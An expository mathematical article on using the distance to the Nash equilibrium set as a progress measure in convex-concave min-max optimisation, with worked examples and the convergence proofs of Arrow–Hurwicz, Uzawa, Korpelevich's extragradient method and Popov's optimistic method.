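# Distance to the Nash Equilibrium Set as a Progress Measure in Min-Max Optimisation

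## Min-max problems, equilibrium sets and distance

In a min-max problem, one player chooses $x$ to minimise $f(x, y)$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. This is a two-player zero-sum game, because whatever one player gains the other loses. Its solutions are Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. Two-player poker is an example. Linear programming can also be written this way, with one player choosing the primal variables and the other the dual variables. So can the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

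Algorithms usually approach an equilibrium through many small adjustments, and proving that they converge requires a measure of progress. When a single player minimises a function, the function's value is such a measure. In a min-max problem, one player tries to decrease $f$ while the other tries to increase it, so a fall in $f$ does not necessarily mean that the players are closer to equilibrium. A natural alternative is the distance from the current strategies to the set of all equilibria.

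### From matching pennies to convex-concave games

In matching pennies, two players called Even and Odd each turn a penny to heads or tails in secret and then reveal it. If the pennies match, Even wins Odd's penny; if not, Odd wins Even's. After any reveal the loser wishes it had shown the other side, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. Now let the players randomise. Odd shows heads with probability $x$ and Even with probability $y$ (probabilities over actions are "mixed strategies"), and Even's expected winnings are

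$$f(x, y) = (2x - 1)(2y - 1),$$

which Odd minimises and Even maximises. If Odd plays $x = 1/2$, the product is zero whatever Even does, and the same goes for Even at $y = 1/2$. That pair is the only equilibrium.

It also makes no difference who commits first. If Odd announces $x$, Even can secure $|2x - 1|$, so Odd's best announcement is $1/2$, which limits Even's winnings to zero. If Even announces $y$, Odd can limit Even's winnings to $-|2y - 1|$, so Even's best announcement is also $1/2$. Thus $\min_x \max_y f = \max_y \min_x f$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this equality holds for every finite two-player zero-sum game if the players can use mixed strategies.

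The general problem keeps what made this work. The strategies $x$ and $y$ come from closed convex sets $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$, where convex means that a set contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The function $f$ is convex in $x$ for every fixed $y$ (it curves upwards or is flat) and concave in $y$ for every fixed $x$. In a matrix game the sets consist of lists of probabilities and $f(x, y) = x^\top A y$, with $A$ the table of payoffs; this is linear in each argument, hence both convex and concave. An equilibrium, also known as a saddle point, is a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ with

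$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le f(x, y^*) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X},\ y \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

At least one equilibrium exists if $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ are closed, convex and bounded, a result restated in *Competing Against Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games with Evolving Payoffs* (2019). There is exactly one if $f$ is strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$, meaning it curves by at least some fixed amount in every direction of $x$ and of $y$. Matrix games have no curvature in either variable. Some, like matching pennies, still have a single equilibrium, but many have infinitely many.

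### The shape of the equilibrium set

Suppose a game has two equilibria, $(x^*, y^*)$ and $(\hat x, \hat y)$. Applying the two saddle-point inequalities to each in turn gives a chain that closes on itself:

$$f(x^*, \hat y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le f(\hat x, y^*) \le f(\hat x, \hat y) \le f(x^*, \hat y).$$

All four values must therefore be equal. So $\hat y$, like $y^*$, is a best response to $x^*$, and $x^*$, like $\hat x$, is a best response to $\hat y$. Hence $(x^*, \hat y)$ is an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is $(\hat x, y^*)$.

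Lou, Hong and colleagues (2013), in *Nash Equilibrium Computation in Subnetwork Zero-Sum Games with Switching Communications*, a paper on two opposed teams of agents that compute an equilibrium by passing local messages, put the consequence as a product. Write $\mathcal{X}^*$ for the strategies that minimise the worst case $\max_y f(x, y)$, and $\mathcal{Y}^*$ for those that maximise $\min_x f(x, y)$. Then the set of all equilibria is

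$$\mathcal{Z}^* = \mathcal{X}^* \times \mathcal{Y}^*.$$

Each factor is convex. $\mathcal{X}^*$ is convex because a maximum of convex functions is convex, and the minimisers of a convex function form a convex set. Similarly, $\mathcal{Y}^*$ is convex because a minimum of concave functions is concave, and the maximisers of a concave function form a convex set. Because the equilibrium set is the product of these two sets, players who have each found an optimal strategy need not agree on which equilibrium to play. This can fail in other games. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road have two good equilibria, both keeping left or both keeping right, but they collide if each follows a different one.

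### The operator F

Most of the proofs in this subject work with gradients and not with $f$ itself. Collect both strategies in one vector $z = (x, y)$, write $\mathcal{Z} = \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y}$ for the set of all such pairs, and define

$$F(z) = \big(\nabla_x f(x, y),\ -\nabla_y f(x, y)\big).$$

Because of the minus sign, both players can move against their own part of $F$, so that $x$ descends and $y$ ascends. A point $z^*$ is an equilibrium exactly when $\langle F(z^*), z - z^* \rangle \ge 0$ for every $z$ in $\mathcal{Z}$, where the brackets denote the inner product. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) uses this equivalence to treat min-max problems as a special case of variational inequalities. Without constraints, the condition reduces to $F(z^*) = 0$.

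Convexity in $x$ and concavity in $y$ give $F$ the property on which everything else rests. A convex function lies above its tangents and a concave one below, so for any two points $z = (x, y)$ and $z' = (x', y')$,

$$\langle F(z), z - z' \rangle \ \ge\ \big[f(x, y) - f(x', y)\big] + \big[f(x, y') - f(x, y)\big] = f(x, y') - f(x', y).$$

Swap the roles of $z$ and $z'$, add the two inequalities, and the right-hand sides cancel:

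$$\langle F(z) - F(z'),\ z - z' \rangle \ge 0.$$

An operator with this property is monotone. If $z'$ in the first inequality is an equilibrium $z^*$, the right-hand side becomes $f(x, y^*) - f(x^*, y)$, which is non-negative by the definition of a saddle point. So $\langle F(z), z - z^* \rangle \ge 0$ for every $z$ and every equilibrium $z^*$. Geometrically, the players move in the direction $-F(z)$, which is at most 90 degrees from the direction towards any equilibrium. The angle can be exactly 90 degrees. In matching pennies, $F(z) = (4y - 2,\ 2 - 4x)$ and its inner product with $z - z^*$ is zero everywhere, so the players always move at right angles to the direction towards the equilibrium.

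Monotonicity gives a second proof that $\mathcal{Z}^*$ is convex, without splitting it into factors. If $z^*$ satisfies $\langle F(z), z - z^* \rangle \ge 0$ for all $z$ in $\mathcal{Z}$, then it is an equilibrium, because for any $w$ in $\mathcal{Z}$ we can set $z = z^* + t(w - z^*)$, divide by $t$ and let $t \to 0$ to get $\langle F(z^*), w - z^* \rangle \ge 0$. For each fixed $z$, the first inequality is linear in $z^*$ and defines a closed half-space. The equilibrium set is the intersection of $\mathcal{Z}$ with all these half-spaces, so it is closed and convex. The idea extends to functions $f$ that are not differentiable. *Monotone Operator Theory in Convex Optimization* (2018) credits R. T. Rockafellar with the general result that the saddle points are the zeros of a maximally monotone operator (one that no further pair of points can extend without breaking monotonicity), and *Eckstein-Ferris-Pennanen-Robinson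 duality revisited* (2024) deduces from this that the set of saddle points is closed and convex.

### Projection and distance

The distance from $z$ to the equilibrium set is the length of the shortest line from $z$ to a point of the set,

$$\mathrm{dist}(z, \mathcal{Z}^*) = \min_{z^* \in \mathcal{Z}^*} \|z - z^*\|,$$

and the point at the other end of that line is the projection of $z$, written $\Pi(z)$. There is only one such point, because $\mathcal{Z}^*$ is convex. If two points of the set were equally near to $z$, the midpoint between them would also belong to the set, and it would be nearer than either, as the foot of the altitude is in an isosceles triangle. The product structure helps here as well: the squared distance to $\mathcal{Z}^*$ is the squared distance from $x$ to $\mathcal{X}^*$ plus that from $y$ to $\mathcal{Y}^*$.

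Brokate and Christof (2025), in *Directional differentiability for solution operators of sweeping processes*, whose real subject is the motion of a body that a moving shape drags along with it, collect the standard facts. From the projection, the line to $z$ and the line to any other point of the set make an angle of at least 90 degrees. Projecting two points never moves them further apart. And the squared distance is a smooth function, with a gradient that is easy to write down:

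$$\nabla\, \tfrac12 \mathrm{dist}(z, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2 = z - \Pi(z).$$

This is slightly surprising, because when $z$ moves, its projection moves too, and one might expect a second term for that. A short argument disposes of it. Let $z$ move to $z + h$, and write $p$ and $p'$ for the projections before and after. Neither projection can beat the true nearest point at the other's position, so

$$\mathrm{dist}(z + h, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2 \le \|z + h - p\|^2 = \mathrm{dist}(z, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2 + 2\langle z - p, h \rangle + \|h\|^2,$$

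$$\mathrm{dist}(z, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2 \le \|z - p'\|^2 = \mathrm{dist}(z + h, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2 - 2\langle z + h - p', h \rangle + \|h\|^2.$$

Since $\|p' - p\| \le \|h\|$, rearranging the second line gives a lower bound on $\mathrm{dist}(z + h, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2$ that matches the upper bound up to $2\|h\|^2$. The squared distance therefore changes by $2\langle z - p, h \rangle$ plus an error of order $\|h\|^2$, which vanishes in the limit. Halving this change gives the formula.

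The gradient formula can fail when the set is not convex. For example, the set $\{-1, 1\}$ on the real line has two nearest points to $0$, and the squared distance has a kink there. *Nearest $\Omega$-stable matrix via Riemannian optimization* (2020) gives the general rule that the formula holds away from points where the nearest point is not unique. Games that are not zero-sum can have non-convex equilibrium sets.

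### The duality gap, and which strategies to measure

There is a second way to score a pair of strategies, in payoffs instead of lengths. The duality gap, or exploitability, adds up what the two players could gain by best responding to each other:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x, y) = \Big[\max_{v \in \mathcal{Y}} f(x, v) - f(x, y)\Big] + \Big[f(x, y) - \min_{u \in \mathcal{X}} f(u, y)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the most the maximiser can gain by changing strategy, and the second is the most the minimiser can gain. Neither can be negative, and both are zero exactly when $(x, y)$ is an equilibrium. The two copies of $f(x, y)$ cancel, so the gap depends only on the values of the best responses. In matching pennies the gap is $|2x - 1| + |2y - 1|$. The gap is easy to compute in any matrix game because each player always has a single action that is a best response, so it is enough to find the largest entry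 of $A^\top x$ and the smallest entry of $A y$.

Both scores apply to any pair of strategies, and an algorithm produces a long sequence of pairs, $z_1, z_2, \dots, z_T$. The last iterate is $z_T$, the strategies the players hold at the end. The average iterate is the mean of all $T$ pairs, and the best iterate is the pair with the best score. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, a study of the family of methods behind strong poker programs, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) judge all three by the gap. The average often behaves better than the last iterate because the iterates tend to spiral or oscillate around a solution and averaging cancels the oscillation, as Lu and Yang (2025) explain in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*. But averaging large neural networks is usually impractical, as Wei, Lee and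 colleagues (2020) point out in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-Point Optimization*, and this is a large part of why researchers are interested in last iterates.

Nguyen and colleagues also note that, on closed and bounded strategy sets, the gap of the last iterate tends to zero if and only if its distance to $\mathcal{Z}^*$ does. How fast one shrinks relative to the other depends on the game. Neither kind of convergence implies that the strategies converge to one particular equilibrium.

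### An example with many equilibria

A small example makes the difference concrete. Let $x = (x_1, x_2)$ have two coordinates and $y$ one, each between $-1$ and $1$, and let

$$f(x, y) = x_1 y.$$

The coordinate $x_2$ has no effect on the payoff. If $x_1$ is not zero, the maximiser can achieve a payoff of $|x_1|$, and if $y$ is not zero, the minimiser can reduce the payoff to $-|y|$. A pair is therefore an equilibrium exactly when $x_1 = y = 0$, so the equilibrium set is the segment of all points $(0, x_2, 0)$.

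The point $z = (0.3,\ 0.8,\ 0.4)$ has projection $(0, 0.8, 0)$ onto the equilibrium set, so its distance to the set is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. Its distance to the equilibrium at the origin is about $0.94$, and to the one at $(0, -1, 0)$ about $1.87$. Suppose a gradient method starts at $z$ and drives $x_1$ and $y$ to zero. The gradient in $x_2$ is zero, so $x_2$ doesn't change and the strategies end at $(0, 0.8, 0)$. This point is an equilibrium, so its distance to the set is zero, but its distance to the origin is $0.8$. We therefore can't prove that the method converges to the origin, but we can still try to prove that the distance to the set goes to zero, because the set contains every equilibrium the method could reach.

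Distance to $\mathcal{Z}^*$ can also make an algorithm look better than it is, because the distance can tend to zero even if the strategies never converge. This happens, for example, when $x_1$ and $y$ shrink to zero while $x_2$ swings between $-1$ and $1$ forever.

Plain gradient play instead keeps a constant distance from the equilibrium set. Here $F(z) = (y, 0, -x_1)$, so if both players move continuously along $-F$, then $x_1$ changes at rate $-y$ and $y$ at rate $x_1$. The pair $(x_1, y)$ goes round a circle of radius $0.5$, so the distance stays at $0.5$. The duality gap is $|x_1| + |y|$, which varies between $0.5$ and about $0.71$ in each quarter turn. The last iterate never converges and the best iterate has a gap of $0.5$, but the average over one full turn is $(0, 0.8, 0)$, an exact equilibrium.

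### Lyapunov functions and measures of progress

Of the two scores in that example, only the distance never went up. Quantities of this kind are named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who used them to study the stability of differential equations. A Lyapunov function is a non-negative quantity that never increases along the dynamics. Energy in a system with friction is the usual picture. For the squared distance the check takes one line, at least when the players face no constraints and move continuously against $F$. The gradient formula and the angle property of $F$ give

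$$\frac{d}{dt}\, \tfrac12 \mathrm{dist}(z, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2 = \langle z - \Pi(z),\ \dot z \rangle = -\langle F(z),\ z - \Pi(z) \rangle \le 0.$$

A quantity that never increases keeps the strategies from drifting away, but as the circle shows, they may still not converge. For convergence, the quantity has to fall whenever the strategies are not yet at a solution, and for a rate, it has to fall by a definite amount. Taylor, Van Scoy and Lessard (2018), in *Lyapunov Functions for First-Order Methods*, look for quantities that shrink by a fixed factor at every step in problems with a single minimising player. They turn the search over quadratic candidates into a small optimisation problem that a computer solves. If that problem has no solution, no quadratic Lyapunov function of the chosen form exists.

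A fixed factor is not the only way to a rate. *Potential-Function Proofs for First-Order Methods* (2017) has a neat example for gradient descent on a convex function $g$ with minimiser $x^*$, where $\beta$ bounds how quickly the gradient of $g$ can change. The quantity

$$\Phi_t = t\,\big(g(x_t) - g(x^*)\big) + \frac{\beta}{2}\|x_t - x^*\|^2$$

never increases. At the start the first term is zero, so $\Phi_0$ is just $\beta/2$ times the squared distance. After $T$ steps $\Phi_T$ is at least $T(g(x_T) - g(x^*))$. Comparing the two gives $g(x_T) - g(x^*) \le \beta \|x_0 - x^*\|^2 / (2T)$, so the error falls in proportion to $1/T$. The distance by itself would have given no such bound on the value, and the value by itself no such rate. Combining a squared distance with a correction term is a device that min-max proofs use too.

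So a good progress measure should vanish at the solutions and nowhere else, fall along the dynamics, and come with a rate. To be useful for running an algorithm, and not only for analysing it, the measure must also be computable. Walwil and Fercoq (2024) point out in *The Smoothed Duality Gap as a Stopping Criterion* that the distance to $\mathcal{Z}^*$ depends on the unknown solution, so one cannot compute it before solving the problem. Without a computable measure, an algorithm may run much longer than necessary. In the paper's opening example, gradient descent on a least-squares problem has a target accuracy of $10^{-5}$. With a fixed number of iterations it continues to about $10^{-28}$, while a computable error measure stops it at about $10^{-6}$.

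The duality gap is usually computable, but on unbounded strategy sets it is typically infinite until the very end of a run. This happens with linear programmes because their prices have no upper limit. Lu and Yang list three measures that solvers use instead. The first is the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker error, which combines the violation of the constraints with the difference between the two players' objective values. The second is a normalised gap, which restricts the best responses to a ball around the current point. The third is the length of the algorithm's next step, which is zero only at a solution. The choice matters because the solvers in the survey restart each time the measure has dropped by a set factor. The normalised gap requires a sequential computation that runs poorly on graphics processors, so later versions switched to the other two measures.

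*Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) builds a Lyapunov function for learning in games from advantages, which measure how much more each action would earn than the player's current mixed strategy. In a matrix game, the function is half the sum of the squares of all the positive advantages, so it is zero exactly when no action beats the current strategies. In poker-like games, the sum runs over every situation a player can face, weighted by how likely the other players' choices make that situation. The zero-sum property removes the only term in the function's time derivative that could be positive. A player can compute the function from payoffs alone, without knowing where the equilibria are.

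A proof can use the distance without computing it. The argument for the squared distance needs the projection $\Pi(z)$ to exist, which follows from closedness and convexity, but it doesn't need the projection's location. When a computable measure is bounded by a constant times the distance, a proof that the distance converges to zero also shows that the measure does, and a solver can check the measure. Lu and Yang give such a bound for the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, the algorithm inside the solvers they survey. After one step, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker error is at most a constant times the distance to the optimal set before the step.

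## Distance to a solution as a proof of convergence, 1958 to 1980

The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is to let both players follow their gradients. The economists Kenneth Arrow, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa studied this process in the 1950s and collected their results in a book, *Studies in Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (1958). In continuous time the rule is

$$\dot x = -\nabla_x f(x, y), \qquad \dot y = \nabla_y f(x, y),$$

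or $\dot z = -F(z)$ for short.

Arrow and Hurwicz (1951), in *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima*, describe an economy in which $x$ lists the levels of production activities and $y$ reflects the prices of the inputs. The aim is to maximise social utility (so $x$ minimises its negative) without using more of any input than is available. A plant manager expands an activity while its marginal social value exceeds its marginal cost at current prices. A price-fixing authority raises the price of an input in excess demand and lowers it in excess supply. Managers need to know only their own technology and the announced prices, and price-fixers need to know only their own market. Convergence of gradient play would therefore mean that this decentralised planning settles down.

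Arrow and Hurwicz knew that the "naive" gradient method oscillates when the payoff is linear in both variables, a result for which they refer to Paul Samuelson. To add curvature, they wrote each constraint as $h_j(x) \le 1$ with $h_j$ non-negative, and raised $h_j$ to a high enough power. A non-negative number is at most 1 exactly when its powers are, so the constraint stays the same, but the payoff now curves in $x$ near the solution. They then showed that the distance from the current point to the equilibrium cannot increase once the players are close to it. From a nearby start, the production levels converge to the optimum. For the prices, they proved only that every limit point forms an equilibrium with the optimal production levels.

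### Distance in continuous time

When the players face no constraints, the distance to the equilibrium set never increases from any starting point, as shown above. The same is true of the distance to any single equilibrium $z^* = (x^*, y^*)$, and the inequality behind it also bounds how fast that distance falls:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, \tfrac12 \|z - z^*\|^2 = -\langle F(z), z - z^* \rangle \le -\big[f(x, y^*) - f(x^*, y)\big] \le 0.$$

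The bracket is the sum of what the minimiser loses by playing $x$ instead of $x^*$ against $y^*$ and what the maximiser loses by playing $y$ instead of $y^*$ against $x^*$. This sum sets a minimum rate at which the players approach $z^*$. The calculation holds for every equilibrium, so the players never move away from any of them.

Holding and Lestas (2017), in *Stability and instability in saddle point dynamics*, obtain this as a special case of a more general result. If $z$ and $w$ are two trajectories of the same dynamics, half their squared distance changes at the rate $-\langle F(z) - F(w), z - w \rangle$. Monotonicity makes this rate non-positive, so the distance between them never increases. An equilibrium is a constant trajectory, so the distance from $z$ to any equilibrium never increases either.

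For $f(x, y) = xy$ over all real $x$ and $y$, the only equilibrium is the origin. The players circle it forever at their initial distance from it, as $(x_1, y)$ did in the example with many equilibria. Both losses are zero everywhere, since $f(x, 0) = f(0, y) = 0$.

If $f$ is strictly convex in $x$, the distance can still stop falling for a moment, but it can't stay constant unless the players are at an equilibrium. *Saddle-Point Dynamics* (Cherukuri, Gharesifard and Cortés, 2015) proves this with LaSalle's invariance principle. The principle states that if a quantity never increases along bounded trajectories, those trajectories approach the set of points from which the dynamics can run forever with the quantity constant. On such a run, the distance to $z^*$ is constant, so both losses are zero. Strict convexity makes $x^*$ the only minimiser of $f(\cdot, y^*)$, so $x = x^*$ throughout.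 Since $x$ never moves, $\nabla_x f = 0$. The other loss is also zero, so $f(x^*, y)$ stays constant while $y$ climbs its gradient, which is possible only if $\nabla_y f = 0$. Both gradients vanish, so every point on the run is an equilibrium, and the distance to the equilibrium set therefore tends to zero. The same argument works if $f$ is strictly concave in $y$ instead.

An example from the same paper has no strict curvature in either player's variables. The task is to minimise $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)^2$ subject to $x_1 = x_2$. With a multiplier $y$ for the constraint, this becomes a min-max problem with

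$$f(x, y) = (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)^2 + y(x_1 - x_2).$$

Its equilibria form a line, the points with $x_1 = x_2$, $x_3 = -2x_1$ and $y = 0$. Under gradient play, the constraint violation $d = x_1 - x_2$ and the multiplier $y$ follow $\dot d = -2y$ and $\dot y = d$, so they oscillate forever. Adding $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ to the payoff keeps the same equilibria but changes the first equation to $\dot d = -4d - 2y$, and the oscillation dies out. From $x = (1, -2, 4)$ and $y = 8$ the players converge to $x = (-1.5, -1.5, 3)$ and $y = 0$, and from other starting points they reach other points of the line.

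On a convex-concave function with an equilibrium, gradient play without constraints can fail to converge only through oscillations like this one and the circles of $xy$. Holding and Lestas show that every trajectory approaches one that keeps a constant distance from every equilibrium. With $x$ and $y$ measured from any equilibrium, this limiting motion solves the linear equation $\dot x = -Cy$, $\dot y = C^\top x$, however non-linear $f$ is, where $C$ contains the mixed second derivatives of $f$ at that equilibrium. They also show that when such oscillations exist, arbitrarily small random disturbances can make the variance grow without limit.

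Cherukuri, Mallada and colleagues (2016), in *The role of convexity in saddle-point dynamics*, extend the distance argument to variables that must stay non-negative, such as prices. When a price is zero and its gradient would push it below zero, the rule holds it at zero. This can only help convergence, because equilibrium prices are never negative and the cancelled push would have moved the price away from all of them. They also assume much less curvature. If $f$ is convex-concave everywhere and bends strongly in one player's variables at a single equilibrium, the players converge from every starting point.

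For constrained problems with a strongly convex objective, the same authors construct a function that falls at every instant outside the equilibrium set. It is half the squared distance to the set plus half the squared length of the gradient, leaving out the components for prices held at zero. For example, when $f = x^2/2 + xy$, half the squared distance to the origin changes at the rate $-x^2$, which is zero whenever $x = 0$, even if $y$ is far from its equilibrium value. Half the squared length of the gradient changes at the rate $-(x + y)^2$, which is zero on a different line. The two rates are both zero only at the origin, so the sum falls everywhere else.

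### What a finite step does

A computer, or a planner who revises prices once a month, moves in steps. Gradient descent ascent (GDA) replaces the differential equation by $z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta F(z_t)$, with step size $\eta$, and projects the result back onto $\mathcal{Z}$ if there are constraints. Expanding the square, and using that projection never increases the distance to a point of $\mathcal{Z}$, gives

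$$\|z_{t+1} - z^*\|^2 \le \|z_t - z^*\|^2 - 2\eta \langle F(z_t), z_t - z^* \rangle + \eta^2 \|F(z_t)\|^2.$$

The middle term is the gain from continuous time. The last term is a new loss, because a straight step overshoots a curved path.

Uzawa's *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming*, a chapter of the 1958 book, starts from this inequality. It already measures progress by the squared distance to the whole set of equilibria, because the optimal multipliers need not be unique. The gain is proportional to $\eta$ and the loss to $\eta^2$, so the gain should exceed the loss when the step is small. Uzawa concludes that if the objective is strictly convex (in the convention used here), then for any target distance, every sufficiently small step size makes the distance fall at each step until it reaches the target and keeps it within the target afterwards.

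The claim that the distance falls at every step is too strong. Uzawa takes the gain to be positive at every point outside the equilibrium set, but it can be zero when $x$ is already optimal and the multiplier is not. Consider minimising $(x - 2)^2/2$ subject to $x \le 1$, so that $f = (x-2)^2/2 + y(x - 1)$ and the equilibrium is $(1, 1)$. From $(1, 2)$ the next point is $(1 - \eta, 2)$, and the squared distance rises from $1$ to $1 + \eta^2$. The players still spiral in to the equilibrium if the steps are small.

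With $f = xy$, the gain is zero everywhere and only the loss remains. Since $F(z) = (y, -x)$ has the same length as $z$ and is perpendicular to it, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|z_{t+1}\|^2 = (1 + \eta^2)\|z_t\|^2.$$

GDA therefore spirals outwards for every $\eta$, and a smaller step only slows the spiral. This happens because GDA uses the gradient at the current point. The proximal point method instead uses the gradient at the next point, $z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta F(z_{t+1})$. Moving the last term to the left and taking squared lengths gives $(1 + \eta^2)\|z_{t+1}\|^2 = \|z_t\|^2$, so the method spirals inwards for every $\eta$. But each step requires solving an equation for $z_{t+1}$, which in general is about as hard as solving the original problem.

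The extragradient method guesses the destination instead. The players take a trial step to $\bar z_t = z_t - \eta F(z_t)$, compute the gradient there, go back to $z_t$ and take the real step with the new gradient. For $f = xy$ this gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta^2)x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = (1 - \eta^2)y_t + \eta x_t,$$

and the squared distance is multiplied by $(1 - \eta^2)^2 + \eta^2 = 1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. These are the first terms of the series for the proximal factor, $1/(1+\eta^2) = 1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4 - \eta^6 + \dots$, so for small steps the guess is very good. The table gives the numbers for $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at distance 1 from the equilibrium.

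| Method | Factor on squared distance | Factor at $\eta = 0.1$ | Distance after 100 steps | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | $1 + \eta^2$ | 1.01 | 1.64 | 145 |
| Extragradient | $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$ | 0.9901 | 0.61 | 0.0069 |
| Proximal point | $1/(1 + \eta^2)$ | 0.990099 | 0.61 | 0.0069 |

The extragradient method halves the distance only about every 140 steps here. The best step size for this function is $\eta = 1/\sqrt 2$, where the factor is $3/4$. At $\eta = 1$ the factor is 1, so the distance stays the same, and at larger step sizes the players spiral outwards. The proximal point method has no such limit on the step size.

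### Korpelevich's inequality

The extragradient method comes from Korpelevich (1976), in *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems*, published in Russian in Moscow. Korpelevich notes that on bilinear functions, which include all matrix games, the gradient method never converges for any step length, apart from some degenerate cases. The new method converges for every convex-concave $f$ with an equilibrium if $F$ is Lipschitz, meaning that $\|F(z) - F(w)\| \le L\|z - w\|$ for some constant $L$, and if $\eta < 1/L$. The players may face constraints, so with $\Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}$ for projection onto the strategy set the method is

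$$\bar z_t = \Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}(z_t - \eta F(z_t)), \qquad z_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}(z_t - \eta F(\bar z_t)).$$

The proof rests on one inequality, which holds for every equilibrium $z^*$:

$$\|z_{t+1} - z^*\|^2 \le \|z_t - z^*\|^2 - (1 - \eta^2 L^2)\|z_t - \bar z_t\|^2.$$

To derive it, start from the obtuse angle at a projection. Projecting a point $v$ onto $\mathcal{Z}$ reduces its squared distance to $z^*$ by at least the squared length of the projection step. Applied to $v = z_t - \eta F(\bar z_t)$, this gives, after the squares are expanded,

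$$\|z_{t+1} - z^*\|^2 \le \|z_t - z^*\|^2 - \|z_t - z_{t+1}\|^2 + 2\eta\langle F(\bar z_t), z^* - z_{t+1} \rangle.$$

Insert $\bar z_t$ between $z^*$ and $z_{t+1}$ in the inner product. The part $\langle F(\bar z_t), z^* - \bar z_t \rangle$ is at most zero because $z^*$ is an equilibrium, so it can go. Next, insert $\bar z_t$ into $\|z_t - z_{t+1}\|^2$ as well and expand. The result is

$$\|z_{t+1} - z^*\|^2 \le \|z_t - z^*\|^2 - \|z_t - \bar z_t\|^2 - \|\bar z_t - z_{t+1}\|^2 + 2\langle z_t - \eta F(\bar z_t) - \bar z_t,\ z_{t+1} - \bar z_t \rangle.$$

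The last inner product would be at most zero if it contained $F(z_t)$ instead of $F(\bar z_t)$, because $\bar z_t$ is the projection of $z_t - \eta F(z_t)$. Replacing $F(z_t)$ with $F(\bar z_t)$ adds $2\eta\langle F(z_t) - F(\bar z_t), z_{t+1} - \bar z_t\rangle$, which is at most $2\eta L\|z_t - \bar z_t\|\,\|z_{t+1} - \bar z_t\|$. Since $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$, this is at most $\eta^2L^2\|z_t - \bar z_t\|^2 + \|z_{t+1} - \bar z_t\|^2$. The last square cancels, leaving Korpelevich's inequality.

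The inequality is tight for $f = xy$. There $L = 1$ and $\|z_t - \bar z_t\| = \eta\|z_t\|$, so the inequality gives a factor of at most $1 - \eta^2(1 - \eta^2)$, which equals the factor in the table.

Summing the inequality over all steps shows that the squared trial steps $\|z_t - \bar z_t\|^2$ have a finite sum, so the trial steps shrink to zero. The distance to $z^*$ never grows, so the points $z_t$ stay bounded and some subsequence converges to a point $\hat z$. By continuity, the trial step from $\hat z$ has length zero, which happens only at an equilibrium. The inequality holds for any equilibrium, so it holds with $z^* = \hat z$. The distance to $\hat z$ therefore never grows, and since it tends to zero along the subsequence, the whole sequence converges to $\hat z$.

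Uzawa had used this last step in 1958 for a price-adjustment rule with linear constraints. The distance from the prices to any optimal price vector never increases under this rule, and Uzawa completes the proof by substituting a limit point of the prices for the optimal vector. Korpelevich also observed that the proof works for any monotone Lipschitz operator $F$, whether or not it comes from a game, so the method solves variational inequalities with such operators.

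### Popov's proof for the optimistic method

The extragradient method computes two gradients per step. Popov (1980), in *A modification of the Arrow–Hurwicz method for search of saddle points*, reduced this to one by reusing the previous gradient for the trial step. Popov's method is now known as optimistic gradient descent ascent (OGDA). Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, reviews Popov's proof partly to make it better known. The proof was overlooked for so long that later authors proved weaker results, such as a 2018 theorem that the last iterate reaches a neighbourhood of the equilibrium in bilinear games.

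Write $z'_t$ for the trial points. The updates are

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}(z_t - \eta F(z'_t)), \qquad z'_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}(z_{t+1} - \eta F(z'_t)).$$

The derivation runs as for the extragradient method until the swap of gradients. The trial point $z'_t$ is now the projection of $z_t - \eta F(z'_{t-1})$, so the price of the swap involves $F(z'_{t-1}) - F(z'_t)$, whose length is at most

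$$L\|z'_t - z'_{t-1}\| \le L\big(\|z'_t - z_t\| + \|z_t - z'_{t-1}\|\big).$$

Using $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$ on each of the two products gives, for an arbitrary equilibrium $u$ and every $t \ge 1$,

$$\|z_{t+1} - u\|^2 \le \|z_t - u\|^2 - (1 - \eta L)\|z'_t - z_t\|^2 - (1 - 2\eta L)\|z_{t+1} - z'_t\|^2 + \eta L\|z_t - z'_{t-1}\|^2.$$

The last term has the wrong sign, so the distance alone may grow. But it is a leftover from the step before, of the same form as the term $\|z_{t+1} - z'_t\|^2$ that the inequality subtracts. So put it into the measure of progress:

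$$\Phi_t(u) = \|z_t - u\|^2 + \eta L\|z_t - z'_{t-1}\|^2.$$

Then

$$\Phi_{t+1}(u) \le \Phi_t(u) - (1 - \eta L)\|z'_t - z_t\|^2 - (1 - 3\eta L)\|z_{t+1} - z'_t\|^2.$$

Both coefficients are positive if $\eta < 1/(3L)$, which is where Popov's step-size condition comes from.

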